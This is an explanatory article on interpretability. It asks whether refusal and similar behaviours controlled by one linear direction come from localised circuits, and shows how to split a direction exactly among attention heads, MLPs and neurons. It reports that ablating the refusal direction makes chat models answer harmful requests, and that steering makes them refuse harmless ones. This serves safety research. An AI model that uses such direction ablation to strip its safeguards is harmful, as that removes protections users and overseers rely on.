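# Does a behaviour controlled by one linear direction come from a localised circuit? Splitting a direction into the contributions of attention heads and MLPs

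## How a transformer adds up its activations, and what a direction and a circuit are

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. One of its better-known findings is that a single direction in a language model's internal activations can control a whole behaviour. For example, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models and found one direction in each that turns refusal of requests on or off. If one direction controls refusal, perhaps a handful of the model's parts produce refusal, and a researcher could find them. Judging whether this inference is sound requires some knowledge of how a language model builds up its activations.

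### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. It then runs these vectors through a stack of layers, each with an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The unembedding matrix converts the final vector at each position into logits.

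Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives. The running sum at each token position, which starts as the embedding, is called the residual stream. The idea of analysing a transformer through this sum comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study by the AI company Anthropic of models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, and through which layers affect one another only by what they add to it.

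An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run side by side. Programmers usually stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large output matrix, which hides the separate heads from view. But as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, cutting that matrix into one block per head and adding up the products gives the same answer, so every head makes its own separate addition to the stream. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, write the update for one layer in this form, and chaining the updates together gives the stream at token position $i$ after layer $L$:

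$$x_i^{(L)} = e_i + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{l,h} + m_i^{l}\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding, $a_i^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ at that position, and $m_i^{l}$ is the output of the MLP in layer $l$. The heads and MLPs are the model's components. Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model in which Su and colleagues looked for attention heads, has 26 layers with 8 heads each, so its final stream at any position is the sum of 235 vectors: 208 from heads, 26 from MLPs and one embedding.

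The equation holds exactly for any given input, but the model is still nonlinear. A head in layer 10 computes its output from a stream that already contains everything layers 1 to 9 have added, so a change to one early term changes many later ones. Anything a component adds to the stream stays there until another component writes its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

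The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but no individual entry is special. Components access the stream through matrices, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. This is one reason researchers look for meaning in directions, which can point anywhere in the space, rather than in single entries.

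Before each attention layer and each MLP, a normalisation layer divides the incoming vector by a measure of its overall size. The common variant LayerNorm, unlike the simpler RMSNorm, first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries. The stream itself is still a sum, but how strongly a given addition affects a later component now depends on everything else in the stream, which complicates some analyses.

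### What heads and MLPs write

An attention head moves information from one token position to another. Elhage and colleagues split this operation into two parts and showed that one can study each part separately.

The query-key part, or QK circuit, determines where the head reads. The head multiplies the stream at each position by one matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ scores that pair, and softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. These weights are the attention pattern. In models that generate text, $A_{ij}$ is zero whenever $j$ comes after $i$.

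The output-value part, or OV circuit, determines what the head copies and what it writes. The head multiplies the stream at each source position by a value matrix $W_V$, averages the results according to the attention pattern, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$:

$$a_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Training fixes the product $W_O W_V$, so the same source vector always leads to the same written vector, scaled by the attention weight. Because the head computes the attention weight separately from the written vector, one-layer models make a characteristic mistake. A head can learn to raise the odds of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK part depends on how well "in" or "at" matches "keep", while its OV part depends only on "keep". The head therefore cannot promote the two correct phrases without also promoting "keep … in bay" and "keep … at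 mind".

If a researcher records a head's attention pattern in one run and holds it fixed in a second, the head's output in the second run is a linear function of the vectors it reads, apart from the normalisation. Elhage and colleagues call this freezing the attention patterns, and much later work on attribution relies on it.

An MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, typically about four times as many as the stream has entries, and each neuron does something simple. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, describe the neuron's input weights as a key that measures how well the current stream matches a learned pattern. The result of the match, after a nonlinear function $\sigma$, is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its output vector to the stream, multiplied by that activation. Leaving out constant terms,

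$$m_i = \sum_{k} \sigma(w_k \cdot x_i)\, u_k$$

where $w_k$ holds the input weights of neuron $k$ and $u_k$ is its output vector. The prompt changes how much of $u_k$ the neuron writes and never changes which way $u_k$ points. Many current models, Llama 3 among them, use gated MLPs that compute the activation in a more elaborate way. Even there, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, set out, each neuron still writes a fixed vector times a number.

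*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) treats attention heads and MLPs as weighted sums in which the input determines how much each entry contributes to the output. For a head, the entries are the source positions, whose content changes with the text, while for an MLP they are the neurons' output vectors, which are part of the model's weights.

### Directions, steering and directional ablation

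A direction, in this literature, is a vector $v$ of length one in the space of residual-stream activations. The coordinate of an activation $x$ along $v$ is the dot product of the two:

$$z = v \cdot x$$

The coordinate along $v$ measures how much of the activation lies in that direction. It is a single number for each token position at each point in the network. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes at least some concepts as directions, and the coordinate along a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this hypothesis and the evidence against its stronger versions.

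Researchers usually find such a direction by taking the difference in means. They run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and record the stream at a chosen layer and token position. They then subtract the average activation of one set from the average of the other to get a vector $r$, and divide $r$ by its length to get the difference-in-means direction. The length measures how far apart the two averages are. This method gives a candidate for every combination of layer and token position, so Arditi and colleagues tested all their candidates on held-out prompts and kept the one that controlled behaviour best with the least side effect.

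Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a direction of unit length this raises the coordinate by exactly $\alpha$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ as it was. Directional ablation instead removes whatever lies along the direction:

$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\, v$$

Ablation sets the coordinate to zero. For example, take $x = (3, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, so the coordinate is $1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6$. Steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(4.2, 2.6)$, whose coordinate is 4.6. Ablation gives $(1.44, -1.08)$, whose coordinate is 0.

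Steering and ablation also usually differ in where they are applied. Arditi and colleagues steer at all token positions, but only at the layer the vector came from. They ablate at every layer and every position, because otherwise a later component could write the direction back into the residual stream.

### Patching, circuits and the meaning of "localised"

Steering and directional ablation act on the stream as a whole. To learn what a particular head or MLP does, researchers intervene on that component's output, most often with activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as three runs. A clean run on the original prompt stores all the activations. A corrupted run uses a similar prompt that lacks the information of interest. The patched run repeats one of these with a single component's output swapped in from the other, and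 the researcher measures how much the model's answer changes.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use the example "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which should be completed with a number above 73. Changing 1973 to 1901 gives a corrupted prompt that keeps the rest of the sentence but removes that constraint. Putting a head's corrupted output into the clean run tests whether that head's normal output is necessary. Putting its clean output into the corrupted run tests whether that output is enough to restore the right answer. A strong effect doesn't show where the signal originated, because, as Sun and colleagues warn, a component can look critical when it only gathers or amplifies what earlier components wrote.

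A simpler option is to ablate a component, which doesn't require a second prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, which removes only the part that varies with the text. Knittel and Pfister used mean ablation to study how many earlier neurons and attention outputs a given neuron depends on. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, the neuron's activation stayed close to its normal value when they kept a small subset of these inputs and replaced the rest with their averages. Makou and colleagues note that the choice among these methods can change which circuit a researcher recovers for the same model and task.

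Mean-ablating a head removes all variation in that head's output, in every direction. Directional ablation removes the residual stream's projection onto a single direction, regardless of which components wrote it. So even if ablating a direction changes a behaviour, the result doesn't identify which heads are responsible.

A circuit is a set of components, together with the connections between them, that jointly carry out a behaviour. (In "QK circuit" and "OV circuit", the word has an older, narrower meaning: a product of weight matrices inside one head.) The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. After A B C A B, the model should predict C. In a two-layer model, this requires a head in each layer. The first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. At the final B, the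 second-layer head uses that information to find C and raise its score.

A behaviour is localised when a small set of components passes three tests. The set must be enough, meaning that the behaviour survives when only the set works normally and corrupted activations take the place of everything else. The set must also be needed, so that corrupting it alone destroys the behaviour. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, turn both into fractions. Let $b_1$ be the measured strength of the behaviour in the clean run and $b_0$ its strength in the corrupted run. Let $b_C$ be the strength when only the circuit keeps its clean activations, and $b_{-C}$ the strength when only the circuit is corrupted. Then

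$$F = \frac{b_C - b_0}{b_1 - b_0}, \qquad N = \frac{b_1 - b_{-C}}{b_1 - b_0}$$

$F$ is the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the effect that it preserves on its own, and $N$ is the share that disappears without it. They call a circuit faithful when $F$ reaches 85%, a threshold they take from earlier work. A circuit can have a high $F$ and a low $N$ if the model has a backup route to the same answer. It can also have a high $N$ and a low $F$. For example, a head that all the relevant information passes through can be necessary but produce none of the effect on its own.

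The third test compares the candidate circuit with random sets of the same size, because the first two tests get easier to pass as the set grows, and the whole model passes them trivially. Shi and colleagues formalised this comparison by drawing 100 random circuits and checking whether the candidate beats at least 90% of them. They applied it to four published circuits from small transformers. Knocking out each of the four did significantly more damage than knocking out random sets of edges from outside the circuit. When the random sets could come from anywhere in the model, one of the four, a circuit for completing Python documentation, no longer stood out.

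According to the survey by Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary all at once, and it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. Those figures come mostly from narrow tasks with one correct next token, which are far easier to explain than refusing a request or flattering a user.

A direction specifies which number in the stream a behaviour depends on, while a circuit specifies which components produce that number and which ones act on it. Steering sets the number by hand, bypassing the components that normally write it. It would therefore work equally well whether one head supplied nearly all of the coordinate along a refusal direction or a hundred heads and MLPs each supplied a little. This means that successful steering doesn't show whether the behaviour has few enough writers to pass the three tests, or whether contributions from much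 of the model add up along the direction.

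## What it shows when changing one direction changes behaviour

The standard demonstration that one direction can control a behaviour comes from Arditi and colleagues. They studied 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. After learning to predict text, all of the models had been fine-tuned, or trained further, to act as assistants and refuse harmful requests.

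### The refusal direction

For each model, the researchers took 128 harmful instructions from public safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests. They recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's request and the model's reply. Each combination of layer and token gives one candidate vector, so Llama-3 70B, with 80 layers and at least five such tokens, has at least 400 candidates.

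The researchers compared the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. Their quick measure of refusal was the log-odds that the reply begins with a token that typically opens a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They kept the candidate whose ablation lowered this measure most on harmful prompts, provided that it met three conditions. Adding the vector had to push the average log-odds on harmless prompts above zero. Ablating the direction had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged. The vector also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction near the end of the network may only raise the score of the word "I", and ablating it would block the word without changing whatever led to the refusal. The selected vectors came from very different depths, from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B to layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B.

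Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from a separate benchmark. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates, and the models gave answers that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. Adding the vector made the models refuse 100 harmless instructions. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. The effect of adding the vector varied widely between models. On the selection prompts, it brought the average log-odds of refusal to 6.9 in Gemma 7B but only to 0.13, close to even odds, in Llama-3 70B. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and leave the best way of extracting a direction to others.

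Arditi and colleagues first looked for a refusal circuit, using activation patching and related methods to identify the heads and neurons that contributed most to refusal. Arditi and Obeso's early experiment on six heads of Llama-2 7B was part of this work. The group reports finding the rough outlines of a circuit but gaining little insight from it. They then looked for features instead of components, guessing that many kinds of harmful prompt all raise one intermediate quantity and that the model refuses whenever this quantity is high. The experiments bear out that guess, but they do not show how the model computes the quantity from the prompt or how it turns the quantity into a refusal.

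In a footnote, the researchers suggested why their search for a refusal circuit had failed. Research at the time indicated that fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, and that it seemed to refine existing circuits or nudge activations towards particular regions without building new circuits. If models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning, there may be no neat refusal circuit to find. It now looks doubtful that they learn to refuse only then. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Kissane and colleagues in which base models, which have had no chat training, already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests. This still fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens what is already there, but it means that any refusal circuit may date from the earlier, much longer phase of training. One team's failure to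 find a circuit with the tools of 2024 is also weak evidence that none exists.

### A behaviour other than refusal

Refusal could be a special case, since developers train it deliberately and refusals tend to start with a few stock phrases. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) ran similar experiments on a less uniform behaviour, asking the user a clarifying question instead of answering. Llama-3.3-70B responded with a question to 42 of 100 requests that had a mildly awkward premise, such as a message with an unkind framing.

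Jalal-Kamali computed the difference in means between the two groups of prompts at layer 40 of 80, at the last token before the reply, using half of the prompts. On the other half, steering with strengths of −12, −6, −3, 0, 3, 6 and 12 produced clarifying questions on 0, 4, 16, 40, 50, 60 and 86% of prompts. The unsteered rate was 40%, so the increase from 0 to 86% reported in the paper's summary combines the effects of steering in both directions. The strongest push was also nearly as large as the whole activation at that layer, which had a median length of 12.1.

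The ablation experiment is more informative. Erasing the direction at all 80 layers cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50. Jalal-Kamali then swapped the two halves of the prompts, fitting a new direction on the former test half, and the number fell from 23 to 5. Erasing a random direction gave 19 questions in the first case and 23 in the second, even though it changed the wording of most replies. This control shows that not every small edit reduces the questions as much. But a random direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions usually captures only a tiny share of an activation, so a fairer comparison would have removed as much of the activation as erasing the fitted direction did.

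The two halves of the data gave roughly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 between the two fits (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). But the model still asked some clarifying questions in each test, which suggests that this direction accounts for most of the behaviour and something else accounts for the rest.

### One head or a hundred

Neither study shows how many components supply the coordinate along the direction, and a toy model illustrates this gap. A writer is a component that changes this coordinate, and a reader is a later component whose behaviour depends on it.

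Suppose that two networks refuse whenever the coordinate along a direction $v$ exceeds 5. In both networks the coordinate is 10 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. In network A, a single attention head writes all 10 units. In network B, 100 heads write 0.1 units each. The coordinate depends only on the sum:

$$z_A = 1 \times 10 = 10, \qquad z_B = 100 \times 0.1 = 10$$

The difference in means has the same direction and the same length, 10, in both networks. Adding 10 units of this direction on a harmless prompt makes either network refuse, and ablating it on a harmful prompt makes either one comply. The components that read the residual stream receive the same input in both networks, so no edit made after the heads have written to the stream can distinguish the networks.

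Removing the one active head from network A takes the coordinate to 0, and refusal stops. Removing any one head from network B leaves the coordinate at 9.9, and lowering it to 5 would require removing 50 heads. Keeping only the five strongest heads of network B gives a coordinate of 0.5, which is far too low for refusal. Refusal therefore passes the tests for a localised behaviour in network A, with a set of one head, but fails them in network B for any small set.

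A single attention head could also write to all the directions that control a behaviour, even if there are five of them, because a head's output matrix usually spans dozens of dimensions. The number of directions that control a behaviour therefore does not determine how many components write to them.

### Control, writers, readers and use

There are four separate questions: whether the coordinate controls the behaviour, which components write it, which components read it, and whether the model uses it when its activations are not edited.

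Steering and ablation test whether a direction controls a behaviour. They show that it does for refusal in the 13 chat models and largely does for clarifying questions in Llama-3.3-70B. Barez and colleagues point out that an edit can affect several features at once or work through a pathway the researcher did not intend, so they treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence and not as an explanation of the mechanism. To identify which components write to the direction, a researcher has to split the coordinate along it into their contributions or intervene on them one by one, as in the toy model.

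The components that read a direction can also be few or many. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. Part of each state was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. When they changed this bit in the residual stream but left the written text alone, the model usually applied the next move to the altered bit. They tested two sets of rules, one based on the quaternion group and the other on the dihedral group, each with eight elements. The change reached its full effect with one dimension for the quaternion group and two for the dihedral group.

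Both models had the same architecture and the same kind of training, and both stored the bit compactly, but only one read it through a single bottleneck. Under the quaternion rules, cutting one attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. Under the dihedral rules, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and a set of four connections accounted for about 69%. This is the closest parallel to the toy model in a real network, in how the models read the bit.

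The hardest thing to establish is whether the unmodified model uses a direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an example with three hidden units. The first copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is always zero, although the output depends on it with a weight of 2. The third copies the input and feeds the output with a weight of 1. With an input of 1, the output is 1. Patching the direction halfway between the first two units, using values from a run whose input was 3, changes the first unit from 1 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so the output becomes $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$. Patching the third unit, which produces the whole output in the unmodified network, gives the same result. But the patch along the direction changes the output only because variation in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, activates the second, which is normally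 zero.

A difference-in-means direction could not include the dormant unit in this example, because that unit has the same value on every input. Directions trained to have a large effect are more at risk of including such a unit. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared trained directions with a patch that copies the whole activation. That patch involves no training, so it transfers only what the network itself computed. In a small Qwen model reading film reviews, patching one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input.

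As long as the changes are small, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole moves the answer by 1 and one part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by −2. The excess arises because a training objective that rewards larger effects selects the part with the large effect and leaves out the parts that counteract it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it targeted the effect of the whole input instead of the largest possible effect, most of the excess disappeared. They don't settle whether dormant pathways are common in real models, and they note that Wu and colleagues dispute one published case. Their result does show that a large effect from changing a direction isn't by itself evidence that the model uses that direction.

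The effect of steering also depends on the size of the vector. Shih and colleagues built steering vectors for two tasks, changing verbs from present to past in a Qwen model and translating English to Spanish in a Llama model. The vectors achieved 54% and 82% of the effect of copying in activations from a correct run at the chosen layer and every later one. But they were 77 and 26 times as long as the normal difference between correct and incorrect runs, and had almost no effect when shrunk to that size. Copying in the correct activation at only one layer recovered less than 2% of the effect. Shih and colleagues picked the two tasks because steering worked well on them, so the results can't show how often this happens.

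By this standard the refusal result holds up fairly well. Arditi and colleagues added the difference-in-means vector at its original length, so at the layer and token where they measured it, the change equalled the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, though they also added it at every other token. Their ablation is better evidence than their steering that the model uses the direction, because it removes something the model itself computed. The remaining weakness is that ablation sets the coordinate along the direction to zero, a value it may rarely have on ordinary prompts.

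### Refusal has more than one direction

Calling the vector a "refusal direction" assumes that it represents refusal. In the prompts of Arditi and colleagues, the model refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so the difference in means could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harm from refusal by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, using two Llama models and one Qwen model.

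At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful, whatever the model went on to do. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat format's own tokens, they grouped mostly by whether the model refused. The difference-in-means directions from these two positions, for harmfulness and refusal respectively, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2, yet both could trigger refusal. In Llama-3, steering harmless requests produced refusals in up to 94% of cases with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

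The harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, though they can look alike if a researcher measures only refusals. Zhao and colleagues separated them by adding a question to each request that asked whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. On harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The model may thus represent harm at one token and form its refusal at a later one. If so, the components that write the refusal coordinate at the end of the prompt may differ from those that detect harm.

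Even refusal in the narrower sense may involve more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to adjust a random vector until adding it caused refusal, ablating it prevented refusal, and responses to harmless prompts were otherwise unaffected. They then searched for cones, which contain all the mixtures of a few perpendicular directions in non-negative amounts. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal, though the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

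Perpendicular directions can still interact. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one, the activations in later layers became less aligned with the other, presumably because later components read from the first and write to the second. They therefore trained further directions with the stricter requirement that ablating either one must not change the other's alignment with the activations at any layer. Several of these directions still affected refusal, though each usually had a weaker effect than the one before.

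If ablating either of two independent directions stops refusal, neither can be a full backup for the other. Perhaps later components add the coordinates along the two directions. If each coordinate is 3 and the threshold for refusal is 5, for example, the model refuses only when both are present. But these directions were trained to change the model's behaviour, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this kind of objective inflates results. The directions are therefore better evidence of what can control refusal than of what normally does. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this concern by showing that changing only the input text could reduce the activations' alignment with one of the directions.

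Joad and colleagues' findings are compatible with this view and cover a wider range of refusals. They used 11 sets of prompts, covering unsafe requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, requests too vague to answer and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each set. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

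Steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, though the wording of its replies differed. For example, a direction from requests that treat the model as a person led to replies stressing that it isn't human. At the strength used in the main comparison, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer with every direction, which left little room for the directions to differ in how often they caused refusals.

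Ablation did distinguish the directions. On a pool of prompts from all 11 categories, ablating the direction from any single category stopped between 0 and 14% of Gemma's refusals, while ablating one direction computed from a mixture of all the categories stopped 81%. The low figures may be partly due to the method, because Joad and colleagues used one layer and token per model for all the directions, whereas Arditi and colleagues had searched for the candidate that worked best under ablation. The success of the mixed direction still suggests that the categories share a large part. Joad and colleagues looked for this shared part with sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They found a small core of features common to the different kinds of refusal and a long tail specific to particular topics or styles.

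On this account, the difference-in-means direction for refusal is a blend whose proportions depend on the researcher's choice of prompts, layer and token, and this choice affects which components appear to be responsible. For example, the directions $r_1 = (1, 0)$ and $r_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A head that adds $(0, 1)$ to the residual stream contributes nothing along $r_1$ and 0.87 along $r_2$. The same head could be irrelevant to one refusal direction and the main contributor to another.

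## Splitting a direction exactly among heads, tokens, MLPs and neurons

Researchers can find out which components write a direction without changing anything inside the model. The residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so its dot product with a direction equals the sum of each output's dot product with that direction. The coordinate along any direction therefore splits exactly into one number per component.

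### One number per component

Take the stream at token position $i$ after layer $L$, and a direction $v$ of unit length. Putting the formula for the stream into $z = v \cdot x$ gives

$$z = v \cdot x_i^{(L)} = v \cdot e_i + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} v \cdot a_i^{l,h} + v \cdot m_i^{l}\right)$$

The activation $(3, 1)$ from the earlier example has a coordinate of 2.6 along $(0.6, 0.8)$. If a head wrote $(2, -1)$ and an MLP wrote $(1, 2)$, the head contributed 0.4 of the coordinate and the MLP contributed 2.2.

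A direction such as the refusal direction comes from comparing two sets of prompts, so the quantity to explain is usually the gap between the sets. Let $o_k$ stand for the output of writer $k$, where $k$ runs over the embedding and every head and MLP up to layer $L$. Let $\bar{o}_k^{+}$ and $\bar{o}_k^{-}$ be its averages over the two sets. The difference in means $r$ and the contribution $c_k$ of writer $k$ are then

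$$r = \sum_k \left(\bar{o}_k^{+} - \bar{o}_k^{-}\right), \qquad c_k = v \cdot \left(\bar{o}_k^{+} - \bar{o}_k^{-}\right)$$

The difference-in-means direction is $v = r / \lVert r \rVert$, so

$$\sum_k c_k = v \cdot r = \frac{r \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert} = \lVert r \rVert$$

The contributions sum to the length of the difference-in-means vector, so dividing each one by this length gives that component's share. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, computed these shares for refusal directions in four open models, with one share for each whole attention layer and one for each MLP.

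The same split works for any other direction, such as one found by gradient descent. The contributions then sum to $v \cdot r$, the gap along that direction, which is at most $\lVert r \rVert$ and can be close to zero.

Each writer's difference vector also has a part perpendicular to $v$. With the difference-in-means direction, these parts cancel across the writers, because the difference vectors sum to $r$, which points along $v$. A head can therefore behave very differently on the two sets of prompts and still contribute nothing along $v$. The embedding usually contributes nothing because chat prompts all end with the same tokens, so the embedding at the last position is identical in both sets.

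Contributions can be negative. A head that writes 2.0 units along $v$ on harmful prompts and 2.5 on harmless ones contributes −0.5 to the gap, although it writes a positive amount on both. Splitting the gap can therefore rank heads differently from splitting the coordinate on one set of prompts. Arditi and colleagues split the coordinate on harmful instructions by projecting each head's output onto the refusal direction, which they called direct feature attribution. A head that writes 3 units on every prompt would score highly on that measure but contribute nothing to the gap. Part of the gap can also come from components writing against the direction on harmless prompts. Siu and colleagues found that attention layers tend to write at right angles to the refusal direction, or against it, on these prompts.

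When some contributions are negative, others can have shares above 100%. Applying the same arithmetic to an output token's score is called direct logit attribution. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example from prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. On prompts where the model was strongly inclined to say the word but avoided it, the MLP in layer 27 raised the word's score by 9.7 and attention in that layer lowered it by 1.2. The layer's net effect was 8.5, so the MLP's share was 114% and attention's was −14%. When the model said the word anyway, the MLP raised the score by 12.4 and attention lowered it by 0.8.

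### Splitting a head by source token

A head's output is a weighted average over source positions, so its contribution splits again, into one term per token that the head reads:

$$v \cdot a_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\left(v \cdot W_O W_V \hat{x}_j\right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_j$ is the stream at position $j$ after the normalisation layer that precedes the head. The bracketed term is the amount the head would write along $v$ if it put all its attention on token $j$. The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is the fraction of this amount that the head writes.

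Moving the matrices to the other side of the dot product turns the bracket into $g \cdot \hat{x}_j$, with $g = W_V^{\top} W_O^{\top} v$. The vector $g$ depends only on the model's weights and the chosen direction, and specifies what the head has to read to write along $v$. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses this form to compute one token's contribution, through one head, to a feature in a later layer. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits output scores in the same way, by layer, head and source position.

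The token with the most attention is often not the main contributor. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the first token of the prompt, where the bracket equals 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on the word "weapon", where it equals 9. The first token contributes 0.08 and "weapon" contributes 0.9.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, studied this effect in real models. They wrote each token's contribution as the product of the attention weight, the length of the vector the head writes for that token, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and a reference direction. They used the attention layer's own output as the reference instead of a behaviour direction, but the factors work the same way for any $v$. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads often gave the first token a large share of their attention, but that token contributed very little to the output.

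They then deleted tokens in order of importance, ranking them by raw attention, by contribution and by two measures in between. In four models, deleting the tokens with the highest contributions damaged predictions most, and deleting those with the lowest damaged them least. The main comparison kept the heavily attended but nearly meaningless tokens at the start of a text, because removing them does disproportionate harm.

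A head can contribute to the gap between two prompts because it attends to different places, because the tokens it reads hold different information, or both. If two prompts line up token for token, the split can separate these causes. Let $A^{+}$ and $A^{-}$ be the attention weights on one token in the two prompts, and let $u^{+}$ and $u^{-}$ be the values of the bracket. Then

$$A^{+}u^{+} - A^{-}u^{-} = (A^{+} - A^{-})\,\frac{u^{+} + u^{-}}{2} + \frac{A^{+} + A^{-}}{2}\,(u^{+} - u^{-})$$

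If the attention weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the bracket from 2 to 4, the token's contribution rises from 0.2 to 2.0. The change in attention accounts for 1.2 of this 1.8-unit gap, and the change in what the head reads accounts for the other 0.6. Prompts of different lengths don't line up token by token, so a researcher has to group their tokens by role, such as the user's request and the fixed tokens of the chat format.

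### Splitting an MLP by neuron

An MLP's contribution splits over its neurons, with $u_k$ again the output vector of neuron $k$:

$$v \cdot m_i = \sum_k \sigma(w_k \cdot \hat{x}_i)\,(u_k \cdot v) + v \cdot b$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, called a bias, that some models add to the output of the MLP. The number $u_k \cdot v$ is the neuron's alignment with the direction. It depends only on the weights and is the same for every prompt, so a neuron contributes to the gap only if its average activation differs between the two sets. A neuron with an alignment of 0.3 whose average activation is 5 on one set and 1 on the other contributes $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$ units. *RACE* (2026) uses the same sum over neurons, but projects each neuron's term onto the total update that the MLP makes in its layer.

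Biases can contribute to the coordinate in three places. The MLP's output bias adds $v \cdot b$ once per layer. A bias on a head's values adds the same amount on every prompt, because the attention weights sum to one. A bias on the output of a whole attention layer belongs to no single head, so it must be a separate term in the sum. GPT-2 has all three biases, while the Llama models have none. If the model adds these constants to the residual stream unchanged, they shift the coordinate equally on every prompt and cancel in the gap.

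### Checking that the parts add up

Since the split is an identity, any mismatch between the sum of the parts and the measured coordinate is an error in the calculation. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, gives an example from OLMo-3, an open model from Ai2. In this model, a normalisation layer rescales the output of each attention layer and MLP before it joins the stream. When the split used the heads' outputs from before this step, the parts summed to 3.05 times the measured total. Multiplying each head's output by the rescaling factor for its layer brought the ratio to 0.9999. This correction is exact because, at a given token, the normalisation multiplies each entry of the vector by a fixed number, so rescaling each head's output and then summing gives the same result as rescaling the sum. In Llama-3.1, which normalises only the inputs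 of its components, the ratio was 1.0008 without any correction.

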